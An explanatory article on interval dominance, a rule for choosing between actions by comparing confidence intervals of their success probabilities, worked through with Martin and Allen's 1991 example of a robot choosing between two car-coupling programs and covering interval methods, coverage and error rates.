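# Interval dominance: choosing between actions by the confidence intervals of their success probabilities

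## Choosing between actions known only from past trials

Interval dominance is a rule for choosing between actions when past trials are the only guide to how often each one works. For every action, the agent computes a range for its chance of success, then chooses the action whose range lies entirely above all the others. If no action has such a range, the agent has to decide on some other basis. The rule grew out of work on probability and decision at the University of Rochester in the 1980s. Decision theorists now treat it mainly as one of several rules for imprecise probabilities, which are given as a range or set of values instead of one number.

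*A Language for Planning with Statistics* (Martin and Allen, 1991) brought the rule to automated planning, in which programs work out a course of action before taking it. Its running example is a robot that works as a railway engineer and has to couple two cars. The robot has a program for this, called Old, which has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 runs. A programmer then adds a second program, New, which the robot has never run. The robot must decide whether to try New and, if New does badly at first, how many tries to give it before going back to Old.

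### The sample size problem

An action's success probability is the long-run share of tries under stated conditions in which it reaches the goal. Martin and Allen count future tries as well as past ones, so a program's success probability stays fixed while the robot's statistics about it change.

The simplest policy is to run whichever program has the higher observed success rate. Old's rate is 0.5. New has no rate yet, so the robot needs a starting guess, and Martin and Allen suggest 0.5 as a conservative one. That guess is high enough for the robot to try New. If the trial fails, the estimate for New drops below the estimate for Old, and the robot goes back to Old. It then collects no more results from New that could correct the estimate.

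Suppose that New succeeds in 70% of tries. The first try fails with probability 0.3, so three robots in ten would abandon the better program for good after a single attempt. Even after a second try, the observed rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, each at least 20 percentage points from the true value of 0.7. After 1,000 tries of a program like Old, by comparison, the observed rate falls within about three percentage points of the true value 95% of the time.

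Martin and Allen consider the case in which New has succeeded once in two tries. Its observed rate is then 0.5, the same as Old's. A robot that stores only the rates cannot tell that Old's is based on 1,000 tries and New's on two.

A more generous starting guess for New does not remove the difficulty. Martin and Allen ask what the guess should be, but the designer must also decide how much weight to give it, and the length of the experiment depends on that made-up number. If the designer starts New off as though it had succeeded in 7 of 10 tries, the robot gives up on it after five straight failures, because 7 of 15 is below one half. If the designer enters 70 of 100, the starting guess is still 0.7, but the robot gives up only after forty-one straight failures.

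The sample size problem, as Martin and Allen call it, is deciding when one has enough observations to be confident of the probabilities calculated from them. Most earlier planning programs did not have to address this problem because their designers assumed that the probabilities were available beforehand. Martin and Allen criticise the systems of two contemporaries, Keiji Kanazawa and Steve Hanks, for settling on one probability distribution without recording how much evidence supports it. Such a system can rank one prediction above another, but it cannot detect when the higher-ranked prediction is based on very little evidence.

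### Confidence intervals

Martin and Allen's remedy is to have the robot compute a confidence interval for each program's success probability instead of a single estimate. The interval is wide after a few tries and narrows as they accumulate. For Old, with 500 successes in 1,000 tries, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.53. For New, with one success in two tries, it covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

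The exact meaning of "95%" needs some care. Morey and colleagues, in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, follow the definition of the statistician Jerzy Neyman. On that definition, a 95% confidence interval is an interval that comes from a procedure which, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever the true value may be. Write p for the success probability, and L and U for the lower and upper ends of the interval. The requirement is then

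P(L ≤ p ≤ U) = 1 − α, for every possible value of p,

where α is the share of misses that the user is prepared to tolerate. With α = 0.05 the interval is a 95% interval. L and U vary from one sample to the next, while p does not, so the probability belongs to the procedure that generates the ends.

If a hundred robots each ran Old 1,000 times and computed an interval from their own results, the intervals would differ a little by chance. About 95 of them would contain Old's true success probability, and about five would miss it. No robot could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of the five.

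The stated share, 1 − α, is the confidence level. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it can differ from the confidence level. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024), a review of methods for clinical trials, treats the confidence level as the "nominal" coverage, which equals the actual coverage when the assumptions behind the calculation hold. When they fail, actual coverage may be higher or lower. For the robot, the main assumptions are that every try of a program has the same chance of success and that the result of one try does not affect the next. If the couplers wear out over the 1,000 tries, intervals computed from all of them may well miss the robot's current success probability much more than 5% of the time.

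*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a study of how well confidence intervals work for testing medical software, recommends that a method should first achieve adequate coverage and only then aim for narrow intervals, since a narrow interval with poor coverage makes its user overconfident. An agent that compares intervals has a particular reason to follow this order, because intervals that are too narrow overlap too rarely, and the agent will then pick winners that its evidence does not support.

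The 95% refers only to how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions were correct. A single interval with fixed ends, such as Old's 0.47 to 0.53, either contains the true value or does not. People often misread this interval as meaning that Old's success probability has a 95% chance of lying between 0.47 and 0.53. Greenland and colleagues (2016) reject statements of this kind in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

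Suppose New couples the cars in all of its first eight tries. The usual exact method then gives a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1. Suppose the programmer also knows, from the state of the couplers, that no program can succeed more than 60% of the time. Then the interval has certainly missed the true value, and it would be absurd to say it has a 95% chance of containing it. The method is still sound. A program with a success probability of 0.6 or less rarely succeeds eight times in a row, and this interval is one of the few misses the method allows for.

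People with statistical training very often misread a confidence interval as a probability range for the true value. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods. They found misunderstandings of statistical results in all groups, and this one was frequent. They also recount that Neyman, who introduced the method in 1934 and developed it in 1937, saw an interval as a basis for adjusting one's behaviour, not as an inference about where the true value lies, so a rule for choosing actions fits his purpose rather well.

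Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, disputes the strict reading with an analogy to medical diagnosis. If 10% of a population has flu, and a test detects 75% of cases and correctly clears 98% of healthy people, a doctor can sensibly say that a patient who tests positive has an 81% probability of having flu, even though the patient either has it or does not. Lee argues that if that statement is legitimate, so is a probability statement about an already computed interval, as long as it is clear what information the probability takes into account.

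The comparison is only partly convincing, because the doctor's 81% depends on knowing how common flu is, and the robot has no comparable figure for coupling programs. Lee's argument may well justify quoting 95% for the method's latest result if someone knows only the method, but not if, like the programmer, they have seen the eight successes and know about the couplers. The dispute matters little for interval dominance, because the rule uses only the ends of the intervals.

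A Bayesian credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, but it requires a prior distribution, an assumption made before seeing the data about how plausible each possible value is. Martin and Allen used confidence intervals and said that all their techniques would be equally valid with Bayesian intervals.

### The rule and its gap

Action A beats action B when the lower end of A's confidence interval is above the upper end of B's. If one action beats all the others, the agent chooses it.

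New beats Old only if the lower end of New's interval is above 0.53, and Old beats New only if the upper end of New's interval is below 0.47. After one success in two tries, neither condition holds and the intervals overlap. Martin and Allen write that the planner then "must give up" on choosing statistically. The robot still has to couple the cars, so they propose that it follow a heuristic, such as the programmer's advice that New is better, until its own experience separates the intervals.

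With three or more actions, the rule can eliminate some without identifying the best one. If two programs' intervals overlap and a third's lies below both, the agent can discard the third but cannot use the rule to choose between the other two.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg defended this kind of incomplete guidance. In *In Defence of Intervals* (1988), he points out that a reason to avoid some options need not be a reason to take a particular one. Suppose someone knows that between 60% and 70% of the balls of a certain kind are red, and knows nothing else relevant about one such ball. A ticket pays a dollar if that ball is red. It would be irrational to buy the ticket for more than 70 cents or to sell it for less than 60 cents. At prices in between, Kyburg finds no ground for calling either choice irrational. In *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, he suggests that rationality alone may only let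 an agent eliminate the options that lose such comparisons, and that any further narrowing may depend on the particular decision.

On this view, overlapping intervals accurately reflect how little the agent knows. This is reasonable for a theory of rational belief, but less satisfactory for a robot that has to run one program or the other. The choice of a fallback rule for overlaps therefore matters as much in practice as interval dominance itself.

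### Origin and name

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, write that Kyburg "apparently" introduced interval dominance, and that it was originally called stochastic dominance. They cite Kyburg's *Rational Belief* (1983), which sets out a theory of interval probabilities based on known frequencies.

Ronald Loui, then at Rochester, brought the ordering to decision-making by computer programs. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 1985) applies it to expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the probabilities are intervals, each action's expected utility is also an interval, and one action beats another when its lowest expected utility is above the other's highest.

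Their example is an even-money bet on a coin. If the probability of heads lies between 0.7 and 0.8, betting a dollar on heads has an expected gain of between 40 and 60 cents. Declining the bet gains nothing, so betting is better. If the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the expected result ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60, and the comparison is indecisive. The same is true of the narrower interval from 0.49 to 0.52, where the expected result ranges from a loss of 2 cents to a gain of 4. A narrow interval may therefore not settle the choice when the options are close in value. Loui's dissertation, *Theory and Computation of Uncertain Inference and Decision* (1987), later implemented Kyburg's system of interval probabilities as a working program.

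Martin and Allen, also at Rochester, applied the same comparison in 1991 to success probabilities that an agent computes from its own past trials. This is a special case of comparing expected utilities, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. They acknowledged that their use of intervals resembled Kyburg's, and they gave the ordering a symbol but no name. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, explains that the present name refers to the better action's interval lying completely to the right of the other's on the number line.

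Interval dominance is different from two concepts with similar names. The "interval dominance order" in economics is a condition for predicting how the best choice shifts when circumstances change. Ordinary stochastic dominance compares two probability distributions by their chances of exceeding each possible level of outcome.

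## How the intervals are computed and compared

To apply interval dominance, the robot needs each program's number of tries, n, and the number of those tries that ended with the cars coupled, y.

### The Wilson score interval

For programs with many tries, Martin and Allen use a formula that they leave unnamed. Statisticians know it as the Wilson score interval, after E. B. Wilson, who published it in 1927:

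(y + z²/2 ± z√(y(n − y)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

The minus sign gives the lower end and the plus sign the upper end. The number z, which sets the confidence level, is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. For a 95% interval, z is about 1.96 and z² about 3.84.

The formula answers the question of which success probabilities are compatible with the observed success rate, y/n. If the true success probability is p, the observed rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With many tries its distribution is close to normal, so the rate falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval contains every p that passes this test for the rate actually observed:

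|y/n − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on error bars for tests of language models, derive the ends from this condition. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality,

(n + z²)p² − (2y + z²)p + y²/n ≤ 0,

and its two roots are the ends of the interval.

For Old, with 500 successes in 1,000 tries, y + z²/2 is 501.92 and n + z² is 1,003.84. The square root is 15.84, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 31.05. The interval's ends are therefore (501.92 ± 31.05)/1,003.84, or 0.469 and 0.531. If New has succeeded in 70 of 100 tries, the same steps give (71.92 ± 9.18)/103.84, or 0.604 and 0.781. New's lower end is above Old's upper end, so New beats Old. With 30 successes instead of 70, New's interval would run from 0.219 to 0.396, and Old would beat New.

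The middle of New's interval after 70 successes is 0.693, slightly below the observed rate of 0.7. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) explains this shift by noting that the midpoint is the success rate after adding z² imaginary tries, half of them successes. At the 95% level, this adds almost two successes and two failures, which hardly affect a program with 1,000 tries but pull the interval for a program with two tries strongly towards one half.

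Most textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, y/n ± z√((y/n)(1 − y/n)/n), which uses the observed rate in place of p to estimate the standard deviation. It works poorly when there are few tries. After one success in two tries, it runs from −0.19 to 1.19, and after two successes in two, it shrinks to the single point 1, as if New were certain to work.

### The exact interval for few tries

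The Wilson interval still relies on the normal distribution, which is a doubtful approximation after two tries. For small samples Martin and Allen switch to the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, which uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower end, L, and upper end, U, are the solutions of

Σ (from i = y to n) C(n, i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2,

Σ (from i = 0 to y) C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2,

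where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. If the true success probability were L, the robot would see y or more successes with a probability of only α/2. If it were U, the robot would see y or fewer with the same small probability. With no successes the lower end is simply 0, and with no failures the upper end is 1.

If New has succeeded once in two tries, the lower end of its 95% interval, L, is the success probability at which the chance of at least one success in two tries is 0.025. Solving 1 − (1 − L)² = 0.025 gives L = 1 − √0.975, or about 0.013. The upper end, U, is the success probability at which the chance of at most one success is 0.025. Solving 1 − U² = 0.025 gives U = √0.975, or about 0.987. This interval overlaps Old's.

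The ends of the interval, which solve these equations, are quantiles of beta distributions, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. L is the α/2 quantile of Beta(y, n − y + 1), and U is the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(y + 1, n − y). Martin and Allen suggested storing the answers in a table because they thought the equations would take a lot of computation to solve, but this is no longer necessary because ordinary statistical software computes both ends directly.

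### How well the methods keep their stated coverage

The name "exact" refers to the use of the binomial distribution, not to a 95% interval containing the true value exactly 95% of the time. Suppose New's success probability is 0.7 and the robot tries it twice. There are only three possible results, and each method assigns one interval to each result.

| Successes in 2 tries | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
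|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.66 | 0 to 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.19 to 1.19 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1 to 1 | 0.34 to 1 | 0.16 to 1 |
| Coverage of 0.7 | | 42% | 91% | 100% |

No method that depends only on the count could achieve exactly 95% coverage here. If its interval excludes 0.7 only after the least likely result, coverage is 91%, and if its interval always includes 0.7, coverage is 100%. Larger samples have more possible results, so the jumps in coverage are smaller, but they do not disappear. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the standard study of the subject, reports that the 95% Wald interval for 100 tries has 95.2% coverage when the success probability is 0.106 and 91.1% when it is 0.107.

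More recent work has concentrated on small samples, partly because many tests of AI systems have few questions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 with success probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95. The Wald interval did worst. With ten tries and a success probability of 0.95, it contained the true value only 40% of the time, because all ten tries succeed in about 60% of samples and the interval then contains only the value 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage was almost always at least 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with 11 tries and a success probability of 0.95.

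Bowyer and colleagues generated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, drawing the true success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true probability only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at all four sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) also recommends the Wilson interval for general use and reserves Clopper–Pearson for when being conservative is essential.

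Kahouadji's results look less favourable to the Wilson interval. Over sample sizes from 1 to 100 and success probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, the 95% Wilson interval reached 95% coverage for about 61% of the combinations, against 14% for the Wald interval. A simpler variant, which adds exactly two successes and two failures and then applies the Wald formula, did so for 75%. But this measure is harsh because it counts a coverage of 94.9% as a failure, just as it does 60%. Kahouadji also estimated each coverage from 1,000 simulated samples, so a method with a true coverage of exactly 95% would fail nearly half the time by chance.

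The Wilson interval has a more serious weakness for actions that almost always or almost never work. For example, a program that succeeds in 99.83% of tries will fail at least once in 100 tries about 16% of the time. Even a single failure puts the upper end of the interval at 99.82%, just below the true value, so coverage is about 84%. Brown and colleagues show that dips this deep persist at any sample size, but as the sample grows they affect a narrower range of success probabilities near 0 and 1.

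Despite these dips, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer, along with a Bayesian interval that behaves much like it. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed minimum coverage. Anglin prefers the variant with four added tries but considers the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals reasonable too.

The choice of interval method can change the result. If one program has succeeded in nine of ten tries and another in two of ten, their Wilson intervals run from 0.596 to 0.982 and from 0.057 to 0.510, so the first program wins. Their Clopper–Pearson intervals run from 0.555 to 0.997 and from 0.025 to 0.556, which overlap by about 0.001, so neither wins. An agent that has time to wait may reasonably prefer Clopper–Pearson for its guaranteed coverage, since the only drawback of its wider intervals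 is that they miss some winners. Shorter exact intervals also exist. *Optimal confidence interval for the difference of proportions* (2023) describes one that Sterne introduced in 1954, which keeps the guaranteed coverage with the smallest possible total length over all results. Another, by Blyth and Still, has the awkward property that a 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval from the same data.

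All of these figures assume that the tries are independent, and violating that assumption can matter far more than the choice of formula. Anglin simulated tests in which each of 5 to 50 people supplied about 30 texts, and a classifier was less accurate on some people's texts than on others'. The interval with four added tries, which works well for independent data, then covered the true value only about 65% of the time.

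The usual correction divides the number of tries by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of tries in each group and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between groups. Suppose Old's 1,000 runs took place on 20 days, 50 a day, and differences between days account for 10% of the variation. The runs then count as only about 169 independent runs, and Old's Wilson interval widens from 0.47–0.53 to 0.43–0.57. Anglin recommends a further adjustment for the small number of groups, which would widen the interval a little more.

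### Errors in the 1991 formulas

Martin and Allen's printed equations for the exact interval have α on the right-hand side where a 95% interval requires α/2. With α = 0.05, each end leaves out 5%, so the result is a 90% interval. For one success in two tries, they print 0.0254 to 0.9747, but the 95% interval is 0.013 to 0.987. Their other exact intervals have the same error. Each end on its own is still a valid one-sided 95% bound. Their Wilson formula correctly leaves out 2.5% at each end.

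The correction makes no difference after one success in two tries, because New's interval overlaps Old's with or without it. It does matter in closer cases, because the paper compares a 95% interval for Old with a 90% interval for New. This makes New too easy both to accept and to reject, and affects how many more tries are needed to overturn the programmer's advice.

Martin and Allen also reverse the condition for using the Wilson formula. They write that the normal approximation is good when the smaller of np and n(1 − p) is less than five, but the usual textbook condition is that both should be at least five, or ten in some books. Their examples follow the correct version, since they use the approximation for 100 and 1,000 tries and the exact method for two.

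Even the correct version is only a rough guide. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check it, because p is unknown. Meeting the condition also doesn't make the Wald interval reliable. With 40 tries and a success probability of 0.5, np is 20, but the coverage of the 95% interval is only 91.9%. The condition matters less for the Wilson interval. When np and n(1 − p) are both at least five, its lowest coverage in large samples is about 93.6%, compared with 87% for the Wald interval.

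### From intervals to a choice

In symbols, with L(A) and U(A) for the ends of action A's interval, A beats B when

L(A) > U(B).

Martin and Allen write the same relation with the dominated action first, as B's interval ≺ A's interval. The inequality is strict, so if two intervals touch at one point, neither action dominates the other.

Interval dominance is a strict partial order. No action beats itself, and two actions cannot beat each other. The relation is also transitive, because if A beats B and B beats C, then L(A) > U(B) ≥ L(B) > U(C), so A beats C. The order is partial because in some pairs neither action beats the other. Martin and Allen call overlapping intervals "incomparable", which does not mean equal, since two intervals are equal only if both ends coincide.

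The planner's choice depends on a predicate called "Best". An action a is meant to be best for a goal, at a given α, if the interval of every other available action lies below a's. The printed formula can never be satisfied, because it requires every action b, including a itself, to be different from a and to have an interval below a's. It should instead require, for every b, that if b is a different available action, then b's interval lies below a's.

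The text around the formula defines "Best" with "if and only if", but the formula has an arrow in only one direction. The formula is the better version because Martin and Allen later add a rule that also labels New "Best" when its interval overlaps Old's. Under "if and only if", that label would imply that New's interval lies above Old's, which contradicts the overlap.

An action wins if the lower end of its interval is above the highest upper end among the other actions. Only the action with the highest lower end can pass this test, so the planner checks that action alone and does not have to compare every pair.

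If no action passes this test, the rule may still eliminate some. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study that uses language models to generate control policies for robots, lists the 95% Wilson interval for every possible number of successes in ten trials. Suppose three coupling programs have each been tried ten times, with ten, six and three successes.

| Program | Successes in 10 tries | 95% Wilson interval | Beaten by |
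|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 | none |
| B | 6 | 0.31 to 0.83 | none |
| C | 3 | 0.11 to 0.60 | A |

A has the highest lower end, 0.72, but B's upper end is 0.83, so no program is "Best". The robot can still discard C. If B had succeeded only four times, its upper end would have been 0.69, and A would have been "Best".

A and B are undominated, meaning that no other action beats them. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, find the undominated set quickly by keeping every action whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end. Here that threshold is 0.72, so B is kept and C is removed. The action that sets the threshold always meets it, so the set is never empty. If only one action is left, it beats all the others.

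The shortcut saves more work when the intervals are for expected utility under imprecise probabilities, because computing each end may then require solving an optimisation problem. For k options, Nakharutai and colleagues need to solve 2k − 1 such problems, k for the lower ends and k − 1 for the upper ends. The option with the highest lower end is certain to stay, so its upper end isn't needed. They call all the remaining options "interval dominant", which can mislead because the name would also apply to B, which beats neither of the other programs.

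The example also shows why we cannot treat overlap as a tie. B's interval overlaps both A's and C's, but A beats C. If overlap meant two programs were equally good, A and C would both be as good as B and therefore as good as each other.

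## What a clear gap shows and what an overlap shows

Martin and Allen write that when the intervals do not overlap, the planner can choose the action with the higher interval, and "with probability at least 1−α, this decision is correct". For two programs, this guarantee holds in the sense that the robot rarely names the wrong one. But once the robot has named a winner, the probability that it is the better program can be well below 1−α, because the programs may be almost equally good.

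### The risk of naming the wrong action

Suppose that New is the better program, so p(New) > p(Old), but the robot names Old as the winner. Old's interval must then lie above New's, so that L(Old) > U(New). This cannot happen if Old's lower end is at or below Old's true success probability and New's upper end is at or above New's, because then

L(Old) ≤ p(Old) < p(New) ≤ U(New).

The verdict can therefore be wrong only if Old's lower end is above Old's true success probability or New's upper end is below New's. Each of these errors has probability at most α/2, so the probability of at least one is at most α.

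This argument holds only if each end of an interval has at most an α/2 probability of falling on the wrong side of the true success probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees this, while the Wilson interval only approximately meets the condition. Because of the error in Martin and Allen's exact intervals, the bound for their comparison of Old and New is 2.5% plus 5%, or 7.5%. The robot must also compare the intervals only once, since checking after every try gives it more chances to reach a wrong conclusion.

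Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, gives a bound of 2α on the probability of a related error, in which the intervals of two equally good actions fail to overlap. That bound is larger because either interval can lie above the other. Mathieu adds that the actual error probability is often lower.

The standard error of an observed success rate is its standard deviation over repeated samples. Suppose the robot has tried both programs equally often, and often enough for the normal approximation to work, so that both rates have about the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side of the observed rate, so the intervals separate only if the rates differ by more than 3.92s. But one rate seldom comes out far too high while the other comes out far too low, so the standard error of the difference is only √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s. The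 intervals therefore separate only if the observed difference is more than about 2.77 times its standard error.

If the two programs are equally good, a difference that large occurs in about 0.56% of comparisons, or 0.28% in each direction. The risk of judging the worse program to be better is highest when the two are almost equal, so it is at most about 0.28%, far below the 5% bound.

Unequal sample sizes raise the risk. With 1,000 tries of Old and 100 of New, and success rates near one half, the intervals have a gap between them when the observed rates differ by more than only 2.46 standard errors, and the risk of a wrong verdict is up to 0.7%. If the robot knew Old's success probability exactly, the threshold would be 1.96 standard errors, and the risk would be up to 2.5%.

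The risk falls quickly as the true difference grows. Mathieu's proof shows that the worse action's interval can lie above the better one's only if both intervals miss their true values or one misses by more than the true difference. The first case has a probability of at most α² when the samples are independent, and the probability of the second shrinks exponentially as the difference increases.

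A gap also gives a minimum size for the difference. After 70 successes in 100 tries, New's interval begins at 0.604 and Old's ends at 0.531. If both intervals contain the true values, New is better by at least seven percentage points.

A gap is evidence only about the conditions that the trials sampled. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 language models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate trial, the intervals for the models' scores did not overlap. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The narrower intervals support a ranking on those questions and prompts, but a buyer who wants to use a model in a new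 subject needs the wider ones.

### More than two actions

With k actions, the robot makes a mistake about the best one if any rival's interval lies above it. That requires the best action's upper end to be too low or the lower end of one of its k − 1 rivals to be too high. These are k possible errors, each with a probability of at most α/2, so the risk is at most

kα/2.

At α = 0.05, the bound is 7.5% for three actions and 25% for ten. Martin and Allen's planner chooses among all applicable actions, but the argument for their 1 − α covers only two actions.

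The bound applies both to naming the wrong winner and to discarding the best action without naming a winner. Naming the wrong winner is much rarer, because that action has to beat every other action as well. The chance of discarding the best action can come close to the bound. Suppose the robot knows from a huge number of runs that Old succeeds half the time, and it has tried nine new programs a few hundred times each. All nine are very slightly worse than Old. Each has about a 2.5% chance of getting an interval wholly above 0.5, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975⁹, or about 20%. When that happens, the robot discards Old but usually still has no winner, because the new programs' intervals overlap.

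The simplest correction is to make each interval wider. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) uses the Bonferroni method, which computes the interval for each of the N actions at level 1 − α/N. It then compares each interval's lower end with the upper ends of the others. The probability that all the verdicts are correct is then at least 1 − α. For ten actions, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.81. The robot then needs about twice as many tries to get intervals of the same width.

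If the only goal is to protect the best action, a milder correction is enough. Setting the bound for k actions equal to the tolerated risk α gives intervals at level 1 − 2α/k. With α = 0.05, the level is 99% for ten actions and 95% for two, so the two-program case needs no correction.

### The share of verdicts that are wrong

So far the risk has been a share of all comparisons, including those in which the robot names no winner. Someone who sees a verdict needs the share of verdicts that are wrong, which can be much larger. Suppose the robot tries two programs 100 times each and both succeed about half the time. The normal approximation gives the following chances for 95% intervals.

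| True difference in percentage points | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.11% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.03% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 0.001% | 0.02% |

Wrong verdicts are rare in every row. But when the programs are almost equal, right verdicts are just as rare, so a verdict is no more likely to be right than wrong. Raising the confidence level does not help then, because it removes right and wrong verdicts in nearly equal numbers.

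Statisticians call a significant result in the wrong direction a sign error, or type S error. Owen (2016), in *Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings*, calculates how often it occurs in ordinary tests at the 5% level. The rate depends on power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real difference. At 6% power, about 20% of significant results have the wrong sign. Above roughly 30% power, sign errors become negligible. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern in comparisons of two classifiers' accuracy, where smaller test sets and smaller true differences lead to more sign errors.

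Low power also makes the difference look too large. In Owen's example with 6% power, the average significant estimate is about eight times the true effect. For the two programs with 100 tries each, the intervals separate only when the observed rates are about 20 points apart. If the true difference is 2 points, the observed difference is therefore about ten times too large whenever the intervals separate. Choosing the wrong program would lower the robot's chance of success by only 2 points on each try, but a programmer who reads the record may think that one program is a major improvement.

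Owen proposes a stricter second test before anyone draws a conclusion about direction. A researcher first tests at level α₁ whether there is a difference, and names a direction only if the result is also significant at

α₂ = 2α₁αₛ,

where αₛ is the tolerated share of sign errors. With α₁ = 0.05 and αₛ = 0.01, the second level is 0.001. The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it counts wrong directions as a share of all results that pass the first test, including those for which the researcher names no direction. Among the directions that the researcher does name, half would still be wrong if the true effect were almost zero.

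The probability that a particular verdict is right depends on how large the differences between programs usually are, as well as on the two programs' results, so the results alone are not enough to calculate it. Nearly all verdicts will be right if programmers tend to write new programs that are much better or much worse than the old ones, but many will be wrong if they mostly make tiny changes.

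*Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) estimates this kind of background information from a large set of published results, then computes the probability that an estimate has the same sign as the true effect. This probability is just above one half when the estimate is close to zero and approaches one as the evidence gets stronger. It is at least 90.7% for one published estimate that is 2.22 standard errors from zero. Sign errors seem to be a minor problem in that literature, but they may be much more common for a robot that tests many small revisions of one program.

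### Overlap and a direct test

Suppose one program succeeds in 50 of 100 tries and another in 65 of 100. Their 95% Wilson intervals run from 0.404 to 0.596 and from 0.553 to 0.736. The intervals overlap between 0.553 and 0.596, so neither program dominates the other.

A direct test starts from the assumption that both programs have the same success probability. The best estimate of it is then the combined rate, 115 successes in 200 tries, or 0.575. The test divides the observed difference by the standard error that it would have under this assumption:

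z = (0.65 − 0.50) / √(0.575 × 0.425 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.15 / 0.0699 = 2.15.

If the programs were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur with a probability of about 0.03 (the two-sided p-value). The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the intervals overlap.

The second program needs 64 successes for the p-value to fall below 0.05 and 70 for the Wilson intervals to separate, at which point the p-value is 0.004. With 64 to 69 successes, a robot that uses interval dominance does not pick a winner, although the difference would be significant at the 5% level in a direct test.

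The two methods differ because the direct test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors and separated intervals require 2.77. With equal and large samples, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for reading charts. If the intervals just touch, p is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half an arm (the distance from the estimate to one end) before p reaches 0.05. In the example, an arm is about 0.094 long and the overlap is 0.044, slightly less than half, which agrees with a p-value somewhat below 0.05.

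When the true difference is moderate, two confidence intervals often overlap even though a direct test finds a significant difference. Koska (2026), in *On asymmetric confidence intervals and the limits of inference by eye*, simulated 20,000 pairs of estimates with a real difference between them. The direct test was significant in 71% of the pairs, and in 43% of those the two 95% intervals overlapped. Koska chose the size of the difference, and a larger one would have separated more of the intervals.

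Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, observed that data analysts often judge significance by whether confidence intervals overlap, and compared this method with the standard test. The habit has lasted, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists among false readings of confidence intervals the common one that overlap means two populations do not differ.

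Martin and Allen make a similar mistake in one of their examples. Their planner compares success rates under two sets of preconditions and finds that the intervals overlap. They comment that "as far as the planner can tell from the statistics", success is the same under both. But the intervals, 0.592 to 0.659 and 0.657 to 0.825, overlap by only about 0.002. Cumming's rule suggests a p-value of about 0.01, which is fairly good evidence of a difference.

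### Getting more from the same trials

Martin and Allen recognised the problem and wrote in their conclusion: "Generating confidence intervals and comparing them is wasteful of the planner's valuable data." They were studying other statistical tests that would use the data better.

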